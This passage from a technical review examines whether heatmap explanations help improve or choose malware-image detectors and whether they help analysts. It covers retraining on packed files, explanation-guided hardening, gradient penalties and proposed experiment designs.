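They also trained a random forest on 50 measurements taken from each heatmap and the image under it. It classified 29.4% of the files correctly, against 5.9% for guessing, and they see this as a sign that heatmaps contain information about a file's family. But 32 of the 50 measurements describe the texture of the original image in the highlighted areas, so the random forest also had information from the image itself.

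### Retraining on packed programs

Among detectors that researchers also studied with heatmaps, the one in *The Road Less Traveled* shows the clearest improvement. Its CNN performed poorly on Windows malware packed with UPX. The researchers packed and rewrote some of the training files, added these versions to the training set and retrained the network.

| Test files | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
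|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 87.7% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Rewritten | 84.7% | 85.2% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Packed | 35.7% | 51.1% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

The extra training helped with packed files without harming results on ordinary ones, and it needed no new malware. But the heatmaps played no part in it. The team found the weakness by measuring accuracy on packed files, and the remedy follows directly from that measurement. The team used HiResCAM, SHAP and occlusion only afterwards.

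The improvement is also limited because, even after retraining, the F1 score on packed files was 37 points lower than on ordinary files. Training and testing used the same packer, so the result does not show that the network would work on files packed with a different one.

A heatmap could have led to a more specific remedy. If the network relies on the overlay that UPX copies unchanged, as the team believes, a developer could remove the overlay from the training files and test whether the network then learns something more general, which the team did not try.

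*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) uses explanations more directly, though not heatmaps. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) searches for changes that are feasible in a real program and alter the detector's verdict. An explanation step ranks the parts of the input by importance, so that the agent tries the most promising ones first. The altered programs then go back into the training set with their correct labels.

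This has an advantage over reading a heatmap because each suspected weakness comes with a modified program that demonstrates it. The ranking only speeds up the search. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to compare the hardened detector with one hardened with an agent that searched in random order for the same amount of time.

### Choosing a network by its heatmaps

If two networks are equally accurate, heatmaps might show which one relies on better evidence. Brosolo and colleagues prefer the network whose heatmaps vary most between malware families, and they regard this variation as a sign of robustness.

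This measure changed the choice of model only on Big2015, where it favoured ResNet50 (accuracy 0.979) over DenseNet121 (0.985). Choosing ResNet50 would mean about 20 more errors in 3,260 test files, and nobody has measured whether it is more robust.

The team could have tested the claim with its own data. The VX-Zoo files are dated, but the team ignored the dates when it split the files 70/30. The Virut family, for example, has 849 files from 2015 and 647 from 2020. Training on the older files and testing on the newer ones would show whether the network with the more varied heatmaps stays more accurate.

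Choosing by eye is also risky because the person may not recognise a bad reason when the heatmap marks one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies this using networks with known flaws, created by adding an artificial signal to the training images of one class so that the network learned to rely on it. It measures whether explanations mark the signal and, in a blinded study, whether people can detect the flaw from the explanations. As the title indicates, explanations may fail to reveal a flaw when the user does not know what to look for.

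Malware images are a hard case because few people could tell whether a grey band a third of the way down a byteplot is a good reason to call a file malicious.

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed studies of explainable machine learning in security and found that only 22.3% aimed to help the people who design models, while 58% aimed to help those who use them. In their worked example, explanations help a designer find and remove misleading features from a network-attack detector. They also show cases where the explanations lead the designer to a wrong conclusion.

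### Penalising a network for using the wrong region

Once a heatmap has revealed a bad habit, developers can try to train it away. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) adds a penalty to the error that a network minimises during training. A person marks the inputs that the network should not use, and the penalty grows with the gradients at those inputs:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_i m_i \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \right)^2$$

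The term $-\log p_y$ is the usual classification error, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The marker $m_i$ is 1 if input $x_i$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise, $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments mostly used $\lambda = 1000$, which made the two terms similar in size. For example, a gradient of 0.03 at one forbidden pixel adds 1000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the error, about as much as the classification error for a file whose correct class has a probability of 40%.

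The method also works without a person to mark the inputs. A developer trains one network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients (typically 2 to 5% of them), and trains another network with a penalty for relying on them, so it has to find other evidence. *Next2You* (2021), which applies the method to checking whether two wireless devices are in the same place, explains that this can produce several networks that classify the same data for different reasons.

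A developer could use the penalty to discourage a malware detector from relying on the processor type in the ELF header. *Right for the Right Reasons* tests the method on an artificial colour dataset and three real ones, using small networks with two hidden layers. There seems to be no published test of the method on malware images.

The network could also learn to use the header in a way that the penalty does not detect. The penalty acts on gradients, and a network's output can depend on an input even where the gradient is zero, as on the flat part of a curve. Setting the processor field to zero in every training and test file is simpler and removes the information completely. The penalty would be more useful for larger regions, such as `.rodata`, that a developer wants the network to rely on less without removing them.

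### Do explanations help analysts?

A heatmap that doesn't improve the network could still help the person who investigates an alarm. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) is the largest relevant study, and it compares how people and models judge the same programs. In it, 72 novices and 38 experts played an online game with 20 Windows programs, 11 of them malicious. Each program came with a sandbox report divided into 15 parts, such as network traffic, text strings and resources (the icons, menus and other data stored in a program). The parts were hidden at first. Players opened them one by one and lost a point for each, so the game recorded which information they valued.

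Experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly on average, and novices 13.7. Both groups opened about four parts per program and preferred the same ones. The researchers also trained a random forest and a CNN on 21,944 other reports. The forest got 17 of the 20 programs right and the CNN 16, about as many as the experts. However, a SHAP ranking showed that the models used different evidence than the experts did.

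| Part of the report | Rank for experts | Rank for random forest | Rank for CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Processes | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| File system activity | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Signature | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Header data | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Sections | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Resources | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The resource section ranked first for the models and last for the experts. The researchers examined some files by hand and found that malware often hides other programs or large blocks of raw data there, so it was reasonable for the models to rely on it. An explanation that highlights this section could therefore teach analysts something new, but it could also send them to a part of the file they do not normally need. For one malicious program with suspicious resources, 96% of the experts who classified it correctly had not opened that section.

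The ranking also suggests a limit of byteplot heatmaps. The three parts the experts ranked highest all describe what a program does when it runs, but a byteplot shows only the file. An analyst who relies on those parts would still need a sandbox.

In another test, the models had to classify programs using only the parts that the five best experts had opened. The forest was right for 4 of 8 programs in one version and 5 of 13 in another, while the experts were right every time. Aonzo and colleagues call the models' accuracy worse than guessing, but someone flipping a coin would get five or fewer of 13 right about 29% of the time. The models' inputs also had missing parts, which were much rarer in their training data.

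In the game, a harmless program that measures disk use carried false alarms from five antivirus products. Of the novices who opened the antivirus results, only 20 of 61 classified the program correctly, compared with 23 of 28 experts. The program may have been difficult for other reasons, but novices were right about 90% of the time on two files whose antivirus results were correct. A convincing heatmap for a wrong verdict could mislead inexperienced analysts in the same way.

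Aonzo and colleagues never showed the players an explanation, so their study did not test whether one would help. *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) showed an expert the results of several explanation methods for a detector of malicious PDF files. Most methods ranked known warning signs highly, such as the number of JavaScript elements. SHAP also ranked `author_dot` highly, which interested the expert, who had never considered it a sign of malware. The expert's interest is weak evidence, because the feature might be a real clue or just a quirk of the files in that dataset. The paper notes that such rankings need not match expert knowledge and that users need guidance on how to act on them.

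### How to test whether the heatmap helps

A fair test for IoT detectors would use ELF files. The malware could come from honeypots and the harmless programs from the firmware of real devices. Both classes would have the same mix of processors, so that a detector could not separate them by the header alone. Developers would train on older files, test on newer ones and remove near-duplicates.

Researchers would train the CNN that makes the heatmaps on the older files only, and draw each heatmap for the class that this CNN predicts. The heatmaps for the training images should come from a CNN that did not train on those images, because a network may respond differently to files it has memorised. Researchers would also have to fix any threshold, such as the 0.3 in the transformer experiment, before the final test.

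The detector that uses heatmap masks then needs several comparisons:

| Comparison detector | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Same network, unaltered images | Whether masking helps at all |
| Same network, random masks with the same visible area | Whether the heatmap chooses better places than chance |
| Same network, only the outline of the mask and no bytes | How much the shape of the mask reveals about the class |
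| Same network on unaltered images, voting with the CNN that made the masks | Whether the masks do more than pass on the CNN's verdict |

Each version needs several training runs because results vary even with identical settings, typically by about 0.6 points in the cutout experiment. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a gain of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance. Ten runs of each version would lower the standard error to about 0.3. Developers should report the F1 score for each family and the false-positive rate as well as accuracy. They should also repeat the test on files packed with a tool absent from the training data.

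Testing whether heatmaps help analysts requires a separate experiment. Researchers could give analysts the same alarms, randomly pairing each with a real heatmap, a heatmap from a different file, or no heatmap, and measure the analysts' speed and accuracy. Some alarms should be false, because a heatmap that speeds up correct decisions might also make analysts more likely to accept false alarms.
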